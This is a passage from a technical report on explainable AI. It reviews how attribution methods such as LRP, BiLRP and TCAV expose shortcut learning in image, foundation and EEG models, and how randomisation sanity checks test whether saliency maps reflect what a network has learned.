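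The team also tested several of the ImageNet artefacts by adding them to every validation image from 100 classes. A pattern of puzzle pieces, which their maps had linked to the class "jigsaw puzzle", made accuracy collapse. The garbage-truck watermark had little effect, which surprised them. The watermark may still have added some evidence for "garbage truck", as the maps indicated. A small amount would rarely outweigh the evidence for whatever else was in the picture.

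### Unsupervised and foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, already trained on a very large dataset to turn an image into a list of numbers called a representation. They then train a small classifier on these representations. If the representation depends on an artefact, every classifier built on it may have the same fault. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the institute of several of these researchers, calls such a foundation model a "single point of failure".

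These models do not output a class, so there is no class score to attribute. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, attributed the similarity between two images instead. If $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number in the representation of image $x$, the similarity of $x$ and $x'$ is the sum of the products $\Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$. Their method, BiLRP, computes an LRP map for each of these numbers in both images and combines the maps:

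$$\text{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_k \text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x)\big) \otimes \text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x')\big)$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every score from one image by every score from the other. This gives a score for each pair of patches, which shows what the two images share in the model's representation.

In a medical example, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using representations from PubMedCLIP, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP adapted to radiology. Most images without the disease came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), while all the images with it, and some without, came from a collection on GitHub. Balanced accuracy was 88.6% overall. The classifier got every NIH image right, but on the GitHub images its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of those without the disease. The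 test set had only 25 such images, so this was about ten errors, and the true rate could be much higher or lower.

BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-19 images as similar because of text printed on both. The team concludes that this dependence on text made it hard to tell the GitHub images with the disease from those without. That is plausible, but the two collections differ in other ways too. The maps had a practical advantage here over comparing the sources, because BiLRP doesn't require a record of where each image came from.

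Their tests on ordinary photographs are more direct. They used BiLRP on CLIP and on two models trained without captions, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. For a pair of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity score came from a logo in the corner of both pictures, while the other two models responded to the truck. For pictures of fish, all three responded to the people in the photographs. The team then trained classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They measured accuracy again after adding the logo to every truck image and, in the fish test, after keeping only the images with people in them and rebalancing the classes.

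| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck results are good evidence for reading maps. The maps identified CLIP as the model that used the logo, and only CLIP lost much accuracy when every truck had one. When the team removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, CLIP's accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%, with no loss on the original images.

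The fish results are less clear. The supervised network also lost two points, so pictures with people may be harder. Barlow Twins lost far more, 7.5 points, but CLIP lost only 2.7, although its maps had also highlighted people.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these behaviours to how each model was trained. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and printed words and faces help with this matching. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to match two altered crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is likely to appear in both. More data of the same kind would not necessarily correct this.

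They also studied models that detect defects in manufactured goods. These models are trained only on images of good items and give a high anomaly score to anything unusual. One simple model measures the distance between a new image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. Its average F1 score (a combined measure of missed defects and false alarms) was 0.92 on five types of product. Its maps mostly highlighted the defects, but some relevance was spread over the background. The team split the relevance by spatial frequency and found that the background relevance came from very fine detail.

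The crude method used to shrink the images had created some of the fine detail. Switching to a better method that smooths the image raised the share of defects the model missed from 4% to 26% and lowered the F1 score to 0.80. Without the fine detail, every anomaly score was lower, and many defects no longer stood out enough to be detected. Adding a blur at the model's input, so that it never received the fine detail, brought the F1 score on the smoothed images back up to 0.93.

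### What the view needs to be true

The first requirement is that the maps follow what the model has learned, and whether they do can depend on the attribution method. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained networks to play Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The networks learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and send the ball through it. As this strategy developed, the LRP relevance on the tunnel rose, but gradient maps of the same networks gave the tunnel no weight.

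The team prefers LRP for this reason, but they could tell that its answer was better because the tunnel strategy was already known. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut has no known strategy to check the maps against. Anders and colleagues also cite research in which researchers altered a network so that its maps became arbitrary while its predictions stayed the same.

This requirement is stricter when a map shows nothing suspicious. An analyst who sees a highlighted watermark can remove it and check how the model's output changes. A clean map offers nothing obvious to remove, so the analyst has to trust that the method would have found a shortcut if there were one. In the coloured-digit test, an analyst relying on SpRAy would have wrongly cleared the network trained with coloured 8s.

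The view also requires that a person can recognise an artefact in the map, which depends partly on how the analyst presents the scores. Anders and colleagues kept the three colour channels separate in their digit test, although people often add them together when drawing a map. The defect detector's dependence on fine detail became clear only when the team sorted relevance by frequency.

Even with a clear map, the reader has to know what the model ought to use. A copyright tag is easy to judge. Hurdles are harder because they do appear in many pictures of horses, and they could be useful evidence in an archive of show-jumping photographs but misleading on a farm. Anders and colleagues accept that such judgements depend on expert knowledge and on what people expect of the model.

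Later automated audits are meant to leave less of this work to people. The method in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) splits the relevance inside a network into separate components. One component distinguished images with the Chinese-character watermark from those without it, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.909. The researchers still had to look at the component to identify it as the watermark.

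## Reading spatial structure in EEG

Attribution maps are harder to interpret for EEG than for photographs. A watermark in a photograph is easy to recognise once a map has highlighted it, but a high score for the voltage at one electrode 1.3 seconds into a trial could reflect the brain, an eye or a jaw muscle. Researchers therefore draw the scores on an outline of the head and compare the pattern with where brain signals and artefacts usually appear.

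### From scores to a scalp map

Sturm and colleagues first applied LRP to EEG using recordings of ten people imagining movements. Five imagined moving the right hand or a foot, and five the left or right hand. The researchers kept only activity between 9 and 13 Hz, which weakens over the motor cortex during real or imagined movement. They gave a two-layer network the strength of this activity at each electrode over three seconds. Each trial in the left-or-right group had 301 time points at 58 electrodes, so LRP returned 17,458 scores per trial.

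The scores of all electrodes at one moment form a scalp map. Averaging each electrode's scores over the whole trial gives one map per trial, and averaging these maps over many trials gives one for a class or a whole model. Averaging over the electrodes instead gives a time course, which shows when in the trial the network's evidence occurred.

For one participant, the averaged LRP map closely resembled the output of common spatial patterns (CSP), an established linear method that finds the combinations of electrodes whose signal strength differs most between two classes. This participant's data were easy to decode, with an accuracy of 94% for the network and 96% for CSP with a linear classifier. Across all ten participants, average accuracy was 75% for the network and 82% for CSP, and for one participant it was only 57% for the network, compared with 81% for CSP. A convincing map from the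 easy participant is therefore weak evidence about what a network learns from the others.

It is also unclear whether eye movements caused the frontal relevance in wrong or uncertain trials, as Sturm and colleagues suggested. They had already filtered out the low frequencies where blinks are strongest. Traces of eye activity can remain after filtering, but frontal brain activity or facial muscles could have produced the same map.

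Averaging loses information when positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose the scores at C3 favour the chosen class in the first half of a trial and count against it in the second half, while those at Fp1 stay slightly positive throughout:

| Electrode | First half | Second half | Average score | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | +3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fp1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Positive and negative scores at C3 cancel, so a map of average scores leaves C3 blank and highlights the forehead, even though the scores at C3 are six times as large in magnitude. Time courses averaged across channels have the same weakness. If C3 scores +2 and C4 scores −2 at the same moment, their average is zero even though the network is comparing the signals for the two hands.

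Ignoring the signs of attribution scores before averaging stops positive and negative scores from cancelling, but random scores no longer cancel either, so a noisy electrode can look important. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues averaged first and then took the absolute value. This handles the swapped signs they found between training runs, but it cannot restore scores that had already cancelled within a run.

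### Patterns to compare with physiology

The table lists the patterns that researchers look for most often. Each has a usual explanation and at least one alternative.

| Where or when the scores are high | Usual explanation | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| C3 and C4, especially opposite the moving hand | Motor cortex | Activity spreading from nearby areas |
| Fp and AF electrodes on the forehead | Blinks and eye movements | Frontal cortex; a weight that cancels blinks in other electrodes |
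| T electrodes and their neighbours at the temples | Jaw and face muscles | Temporal cortex; the part of the motor cortex that controls the face |
| O electrodes at the back | Visual response to the cue | Neck muscles |
| One isolated electrode | Loose contact or a faulty sensor | A narrow but real signal, such as the heartbeat at the edge of the cap |
| A short period at a fixed delay after the cue | Visual response or a glance at the cue | Preparation for the movement |

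A classifier that distinguishes left from right hand movements can compare electrodes C3 and C4, so an attribution map averaged over both classes may highlight both electrodes. The side opposite the moving hand is informative only if the analyst maps each class separately.

Artefacts can appear outside the locations listed in the table. According to *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026), the artefact from a strong muscle contraction, such as clenching the teeth, can spread over much of the scalp. Sweat and shifting electrodes add slow drifts. If people regularly blink after a stimulus, the blinks can be mistaken for a brain response to it.

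Timing can help identify eye artefacts. In the four-class dataset with arrow cues, *Human-AI Teaming Using Large Language Models* describes fast changes in the eye channels soon after the arrow appears. Participants seem to have blinked and looked towards its tip, probably in all four classes, not only those with vertical arrows. These changes remained after a 4 Hz high-pass filter, which the winner of the original competition and several later teams had used to remove eye artefacts.

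Maps of single trials have pointed to several such artefacts. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, examined networks that distinguish alert drivers from drowsy ones. In one trial, the scores were high at TP7, where the signal jumped as if the sensor had come loose. In another, the network relied on high-frequency muscle noise. Many correctly classified "alert" trials contained similar noise, probably because awake people tense their scalp muscles.

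The team also studied an experiment in which participants spelled words through a brain–computer interface and saw whether it had picked the right letter. The network used blinks as evidence that the letter was correct. Cui and colleagues think participants may have relaxed and blinked after staring at the screen.

The researchers want blinks removed from the spelling data but not from the driving data. Blinking is a real sign of wakefulness, and accuracy for one driver fell by about 30 percentage points after eye activity was removed. Blinks are artefacts in both datasets, but a drowsiness alarm that uses them may keep working on the road, so relying on them need not be a shortcut.

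### The fist study in detail

The study by Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to detect a shortcut with these scalp patterns. It used a heartbeat task as a positive control, meaning a task whose correct solution is known in advance. LaBraM had to mark the 20 milliseconds around the peak of each heartbeat in recordings of 41 people in virtual reality, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 75.0%.

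Relevance concentrated at Iz, which is good evidence that LRP can locate an artefact in a network like LaBraM. But this is an easy case, because the heartbeat was strongest at one electrode at the edge of the cap, where there was little other signal to confuse it with. Eye movements and frontal brain activity both reach the forehead electrodes, and the control does not test whether a map can help tell them apart.

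For the fist task, the team used 64-electrode recordings of 106 people. They trained on 80% of the people, chose settings on another 10% and tested on the remaining 10%. They trained three versions of LaBraM five times each and compared them with CSP:

| Model | Average balanced accuracy on new people |
|---|---|
| LaBraM, all pretrained weights retrained | 62.5% |
| LaBraM, trained from random weights | 51.0% |
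| LaBraM, pretrained weights frozen, new classifier on top | 50.2% |
| CSP with a linear classifier | 57.6% |

The 62.5% is the average of five runs, two above 70% and three close to chance. The ten runs of the other two versions were also close to chance. CSP's 57.6% suggests that the recordings held some information that carried over to new people, and that 13 of the 15 networks largely missed it.

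#### Which electrodes stood out

To check their impression of the maps, the team scaled each run's scores to add up to 100% and compared each electrode with all the others. The highest median shares were at AF7 (4.7%), AF8 (4.5%), Fp1 (4.2%) and Fp2 (3.6%), all on the forehead, while a typical electrode had about 1.3%. Seven other electrodes also stood out: Fpz, AF3, AF4, F5, F7, F8 and T9. C3 and C4 did not.

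These figures pool all 15 runs, so they mostly describe the 13 that failed. In the two successful models, relevance was on one side of the head, at the temple and the front side. Across the 15 runs, models with a larger share of relevance at FT7, near the left temple, tended to be more accurate on new people, with a strong rank correlation of 0.825. However, the accuracy ranking of the 13 weak runs depends on small differences around chance. The runs also used three training methods, which could affect both the maps and the accuracy.

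#### The perturbation test

To test sensitivity, the team overwrote ten electrodes in order of relevance. If $x^{(s)}$ is the trial after $s$ electrodes have gone and $L$ is 10, the result is

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \mathrm{sign}\big(f(x)\big)\sum_{s=1}^{L}\big(f(x)-f(x^{(s)})\big)\Big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over the 596 test trials. The network's output is positive for one hand and negative for the other, so the sign makes any change towards zero count as positive.

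| Order in which electrodes were overwritten | Average change in output |
|---|---|
| LRP, ranked separately for each trial | 0.80 |
| LRP, one averaged map for all trials | 0.39 |
| Gradient times input, ranked for each trial | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input, one averaged map | 0.10 |
| Random | 0.05 |

LRP identified influential electrodes much better than gradient times input did. However, the single averaged LRP map shown in the paper was only about half as good at identifying them as the maps of separate trials.

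The team ran this test only on the most accurate model, which did not have the forehead pattern. They therefore did not establish that the forehead models were sensitive to the forehead electrodes, though the LRP result makes this likely.

It is harder to tell whether those models relied on eye movements. Their accuracy on new people was already close to chance, so removing the forehead signal could not lower it much. Any reliance would show up as a drop in accuracy on the training data, which the team did not measure. The models might have learned to tell left from right by glances, or they might have memorised individual training trials, using eye signals because these are large and distinctive. Either would produce maps that highlight the forehead and poor results on new people.

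#### Removing the face-area electrodes

The successful models raised a different suspicion because their most relevant electrodes lay closer to parts of the motor cortex linked to the face and eyes than to the hand area. In its follow-up, the team therefore left out ten electrodes: T9, T7, FT7, FC5, C5 and their five counterparts on the right. It also trained 20 models with only these ten.

| Electrodes available | Median balanced accuracy | Mean balanced accuracy |
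|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 73.6% | 66.4% |
| Only the ten face-area electrodes | Not reported | 63.5% |
| All except those ten | 53.0% | 58.4% |

The loss looks larger in the medians than in the means. With all 64 electrodes, the middle half of the runs ranged from 54.5% to 76.7%, so training often failed even then. Removing the ten electrodes apparently made successful training less common. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.028). The ten electrodes alone worked almost as well as all 64.

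Some of what the models lost may have come from the hand area, because C5 and C6 sit next to C3 and C4 and pick up some of its signal. The team also did not remove ten electrodes from elsewhere on the head for comparison. Because they trained new models, the result shows what a network can learn without these electrodes, which may differ from what the original two models used.

If the successful models did rely on the brain activity that controls the eyes, they would be using a shortcut that is not an artefact. The signal would be cortical, but it would indicate where people looked rather than which fist they meant to close. Artefacts can also raise accuracy. In *Decoding working memory-related information from repeated psychophysiological EEG experiments* (2022), the most accurate of four networks appeared to use artefact activity that remained after cleaning.

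A separate study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026), supports the suspicion about these recordings. It tested pretrained EEG networks on four-class movement and imagery tasks from the same collection. The researchers set the signals from electrodes over each task's expected brain region to zero, then did the same for a control region that should not matter. On most datasets, removing the control region had little effect, but on these two tasks, most networks lost more accuracy without the control region than without the expected one. Širca and colleagues attribute this to eye movements.

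They then left both tasks out of their attribution maps, so their finding that the maps broadly fit known physiology comes from datasets where they had less reason to expect a fault. Even in those datasets, three of the networks had relevance at the front of the head in a left-or-right imagery task, while two others did not. Širca and colleagues call plausible maps necessary but not sufficient evidence of trustworthy decoding.

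### Testing for an artefact as a concept

A scalp map gives a location and leaves the reader to guess the kind of signal. Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, tried to test for the kind of signal directly. They used a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) on BENDR, another pretrained EEG network. For eye movements, it works like this:

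1. Collect EEG segments that annotators have marked as eye movements, and a set of random segments.
2. Pass both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept vector $v$.
4. For each left-fist trial $x$, calculate whether the "left" score would rise if the activations moved slightly along $v$.
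5. Count the share of trials in which it would rise.

If $a(x)$ is the layer's activations and $h$ is the rest of the network, the fourth step calculates

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of trials with $S(x)$ above zero. If 80 of 100 left-fist trials have a positive $S(x)$, the score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 means the concept pushes the output up about as often as down. The team repeated the procedure with 50 random sets to test whether a score differed reliably from 0.5.

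Madsen and colleagues used the same left-or-right fist recordings as Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues, with 105 of the participants and 19 electrodes. They reached a balanced accuracy of about 83%. As a check, they used the fist movements as concepts. Left-fist examples raised the "left" score and right-fist examples lowered it.

They also built concepts from brain areas by estimating each area's activity from resting EEG and picking segments in which its alpha activity was unusually high or low. The concept for the right motor and touch areas raised the "left" score in all five parts of the network they examined. The concept for the same areas on the left lowered it or had no significant effect. This fits the fact that each side of the brain controls the opposite hand. Primary visual cortex had no significant effect on either side. Two other visual areas did in the final layer, but the team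 could not say whether the cue was responsible.

The eye-movement concept lowered the "left" score, but this may not mean that BENDR had avoided the shortcut. Madsen and colleagues caution that eye movements might lower the score for both hands by adding noise. The concept also combined eye movements in every direction, so its vector may not capture the difference between left and right that a network would need in order to use glances. Separate concepts for leftward and rightward glances would make a better test.

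TCAV requires the analyst to name the suspected artefact and find examples of it, but it can detect a signal spread over many electrodes that a reader could easily miss on a scalp map. Like the attribution formulas, it measures sensitivity, not reliance.

### Comparing maps with known sources

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, simulated EEG recordings because real ones rarely come with a known answer. They placed signal sources at chosen points in a model of the head, calculated how the signal from each source would spread to 62 electrodes, and added noise. They then trained convolutional networks on separate tasks that depended on the timing, frequency or location of the signal, and compared twelve attribution methods.

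For timing and frequency, the score was the share of the total attribution that fell where the signal was. DeepLIFT scored highest, followed closely by LRP and gradient times input. DeepLIFT resembles LRP, but it passes back the difference between the network's activations for the real input and for a baseline.

That measure does not work for location, because volume conduction carries some of the source's signal to every electrode. The researchers therefore compared the attribution map $A$ with the true scalp pattern $B$ by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two have the same shape:

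$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\sum_i A_iB_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i A_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i B_i^2}}$$

GradCAM and ScoreCAM, which both build their maps from a late layer of the network, scored highest on location. DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient times input scored somewhat lower but still did well. ScoreCAM's maps changed little after the researchers randomised the network's weights, so its high score cannot mainly reflect what the network had learned. GradCAM's maps did change, but its accuracy fell faster than that of other methods when the signal was very weak. GradCAM also cannot score single electrodes in the many EEG networks that mix electrodes in an early layer.

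A map can be very similar to the source without correctly explaining what the network used. Suppose a source reaches three electrodes with strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the network uses only the first. The correct map is then 1, 0, 0, and its cosine similarity to the source is 0.88. A map with equal scores everywhere gets 0.86, although it contains no information about location. The source in the simulation is known, but nobody knows which of the electrodes carrying its signal each network used.

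Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues chose LRP partly because of this comparison. It supports their choice only indirectly, since LaBraM is a transformer and the simulated tests used convolutional networks. The simulations also contained no blinks, muscle activity or faulty sensors. They are evidence that some methods can locate a brain signal in noise, but they do not measure how often a map would reveal that a network had learned an artefact.

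Cui and colleagues instead used real recordings from the arrow-cue, spelling and driving experiments. They could not compare maps with true sources, so they tested whether the scores predicted changes in the output. For each trial, they set a short stretch of one electrode's signal to zero, recorded how the output changed, and repeated this 100 times at random places. A good map should assign high total scores to the stretches whose removal changes the output most.

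The median correlation between scores and changes ranged from 0.4 to 1 across conditions for gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT. It was mostly around zero for the size of the gradient and two related methods, which is no better than for random maps.

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal found the gradient fairly good at locating the relevant electrodes. This need not conflict with Cui and colleagues' result, because the two studies measure different things. A gradient can be large at the right electrode and still fail to predict what happens when the signal there becomes zero, because that also depends on how large the signal was. Cui and colleagues' test favours methods that take the signal's value into account.

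Replacing signals with zeros can also affect a network for reasons unrelated to the information the signals carried. When Širca and colleagues set each electrode to zero with a probability of one half, the network BrainOmni lost 12.8 percentage points of accuracy on average. When they removed the electrodes from the input instead, it lost only 2.4 points.

Even the better methods sometimes failed on single trials. In one wrongly classified trial, the map highlighted CP3, but setting that electrode's signal to zero raised the predicted probability from 0.60 to 0.98. Another network's map of the same kind of pattern had passed the checks. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend printing test results beside each single-trial map, because a map's appearance does not show whether it is accurate.

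Comparing several attribution methods is a weaker safeguard. Knispel, Brenner and colleagues (2022) did this for hospital recordings labelled normal or abnormal in *Consistency of Feature Importance Algorithms for Interpretable EEG Abnormality Detection*. They found that LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients largely agreed, while Guided GradCAM differed. They had arranged 21 electrodes on a grid of 35 positions and filled the other 14 with zeros. Guided GradCAM gave scores to some of these 14 positions, although they contained no EEG.

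The empty places are a useful check because they contain nothing that can distinguish one recording from another. Agreement between the other three is less informative because all three use similar calculations and could share the same errors. *EEG-Xplain* (2026) compared methods on several pretrained networks and found that no method was best for every network and task. Its results were generally more reliable about where the relevant signal was than about when it occurred.

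### One location, several sources

An accurate map can leave the source of a signal in doubt. *EEG-Xplain* reports relevance at the front of the head for depression and describes it as consistent with clinical knowledge. In the fist task, relevance at the forehead led researchers to suspect eye movements. Both interpretations rest on reasonable expectations about the task, but people with depression may also blink or move their eyes differently, which would produce a similar scalp map.

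Expectations can also make an unlikely explanation look plausible. For a trial of imagined tongue movement, Cui and colleagues' map highlighted the electrodes P1 and POz, which they describe as closest to the tongue area. That area is low on the side of the motor cortex, while POz is on the midline towards the back of the head. The tongue cue was an arrow that was still on the screen during the first part of the signal they analysed, so a visual response would explain the map at least as well.

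Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues had the same problem when they trained LaBraM to predict how people felt in virtual reality. For arousal, the maps highlighted P6, an electrode that earlier research had linked to arousal, and a group of electrodes near the top of the head. Participants reported their feelings by moving a thumb on a touchpad, so the second group might reflect thumb movement. The team thinks it more likely reflects arousal itself, because it was absent from the maps for predicting whether feelings were positive or negative, which participants reported the same way. But people might move their thumbs more often when they are aroused, which would make thumb movement useful for predicting arousal but not whether feelings were positive or negative. Balanced accuracy was only about 55% in both tasks, no better than CSP.

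Relevance for positive and negative feelings was strongest at T7 and TP7, near the left temple. Earlier research had linked T7 to such feelings, but both electrodes are close to muscles used in smiling and jaw clenching, so the team could not tell whether the relevance reflected brain or muscle activity. *EEG-Xplain* also reports relevance over the temporal lobes for abnormal recordings and treats it as clinically sensible, though signals from jaw tension could reach the same electrodes.

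Frequency would help separate these sources, since muscle activity is usually strongest above 20 Hz. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues' scalp maps add up scores over time, so they contain no frequency information. Their networks received frequencies up to 45 Hz in the virtual-reality task and 75 Hz in the fist task, and these ranges can include both muscle and cortical activity. Removing the higher frequencies and measuring accuracy again would be more informative than another map of the same electrodes, although muscle and brain activity overlap in frequency.

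## The case for testing the attribution method first

An attribution map can look convincing even when it has little to do with what the network learned. Julius Adebayo, Been Kim and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should test an attribution method before they interpret its maps. If the method would produce the same map for an untrained network, the map cannot be evidence of what the trained network learned.

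Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate this with a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. They mapped an X-ray using Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient method that sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU. They then replaced all the network's weights with random numbers and made a second map of the same X-ray, which was virtually indistinguishable from the first. A radiologist who found the first map medically sensible would have had to accept the second too, although the random network had learned nothing about bones.

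### The two randomisation tests

The weight randomisation test checks whether the maps depend on the network's weights:

1. Make attribution maps of some images with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random values and make the maps again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. At each step, compare the new maps with the original ones.

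Adebayo and colleagues also ran a version in which they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as they were.

The label randomisation test checks whether the maps depend on the relationship between the images and their labels:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training images.
2. Train a second network of the same design on the shuffled data. The team continued until it fitted more than 95% of the training examples, which it could do only by memorising them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing.
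3. Make maps of the same test images with both networks and compare them.

If a model were retrained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and its attribution maps stayed the same, the maps could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

The team compared maps using three measures. Rank correlation orders the pixels of each map by score and measures how well the two orders agree. The team calculated it both with and without the signs of the scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average, spread and pattern of scores in small patches. The third measure correlates histograms of gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map. All of these were close to zero when the team compared a gradient map with random noise.

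### Results on image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more fragmented |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
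| Guided Backprop | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit keeps positive scores |

Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided Backprop map, also produced almost the same map when the model's weights were random. The team concluded that the gradient and GradCAM pass the test and that Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM fail it.

The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depend on how one compares the maps. In the Inception v3 maps of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The rank correlation between the maps from the original and randomised models was also still high when computed on absolute values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

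The outline survives because these methods multiply by the input. Consider four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.5 | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | 0.4 | −2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input, random | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

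The two networks' scores have opposite signs at both bright pixels, but a map of the scores' absolute values shows the same object on an empty background for each network.

This could matter for EEG because blinks produce large voltages at the forehead, so a method that multiplies by the signal could give high scores there even in an untrained network. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues had a good reason to ignore the signs of their scores in the first study, since the signs swapped between training runs. But the signs also showed the clearest change in the 2018 tests. Maps from a version of the same network with random weights would help show how much of a forehead pattern comes from signal size alone.

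Later summaries sometimes omit this mixed result. Sarpong and Commey list gradient times input and integrated gradients as passing both tests, based on the 2018 paper. That fits the signed scores but not how the maps look. They also list LRP with the epsilon rule as passing the weight test, but *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that LRP maps of a bird kept the bird's structure after several blocks of the network were randomised. That paper also introduced a modified version of LRP, which removed much of the structure. It is less clear whether this makes the modified version a better explanation, because a method can also pass by adding noise.

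### Why some maps resemble edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly similar to some attribution maps, especially those of the guided methods. The edges of an object often lie where a person expects the important evidence to be, so the resemblance is easy to miss.

They traced one cause to the structure of convolutional networks, using a network with a single small filter. The filter slides over the image, a ReLU sets negative results to zero, and the network adds up what remains. For a one-dimensional image, the output is

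$$f(x)=\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_{-1}x_{i-1}+w_0x_i+w_1x_{i+1}\big)$$

The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units, meaning those with a positive result. Suppose the weights are 1, 1 and −1, and the image changes from a brightness of 1 to a brightness of 5:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
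| Filter result | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The image continues at the same brightness on both sides. The gradient is 1 in the flat areas and differs only around the step, where one unit is inactive. This pattern appears without any training. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but they do not prove it.

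### Noise and inherited structure

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that an explanation should depend on the model's weights, but they object to ranking attribution methods by how much their maps change when those weights are randomised. The team includes Lapuschkin, Montavon, Müller and Samek, whose case for reading LRP maps appears earlier in this report.

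One study found that two kinds of test ranked attribution methods differently. The first test, run on three ImageNet networks, replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how far the output fell. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP found influential patches much better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. The second test, weight randomisation, ranked Guided Backprop below the last three methods.

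One reason is that noise gets a good score in the randomisation test. In each patch, SSIM multiplies two factors. One compares the average scores of the maps $A$ and $B$, and the other, $s$, compares their spread and pattern:

$$s=\frac{c+2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c+\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)}$$

Here cov is the covariance of the two maps, var is the variance of each, and $c$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.4, this second factor is about 0.4. For two maps of unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. Since the test treats lower similarity as better, the noise maps score better, although they contain no information about either network. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so sharply from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, which gives gradient maps an advantage.

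Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. They divide the network into trained lower layers $\phi$ and random upper layers $g$:

$$f(x)=g\big(\phi(x)\big)$$

A pixel that the lower layers do not respond to cannot affect the output, whatever the upper layers do, so a good attribution method should give it a score of zero before and after the upper layers are randomised. In one experiment, the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth were randomised, and LRP maps still had little relevance on a lake and on grass, and still highlighted the outline of a fish.

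Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Take a group of $n_L$ strong activations, each at least $K$ times as large as any in a group of $n_S$ weak ones, and give them all random weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group's total equals or exceeds it is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right),\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{n_S}{n_L}}$$

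With groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3%. A region that strongly activates the lower layers therefore usually stands out in the map even when everything above them is random.

Some networks, such as ResNets, have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. In one experiment, randomising a late layer of a ResNet-34 left its scores for the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the original ones. The network was still doing much the same calculation, so a large change in the attribution map would have been misleading.

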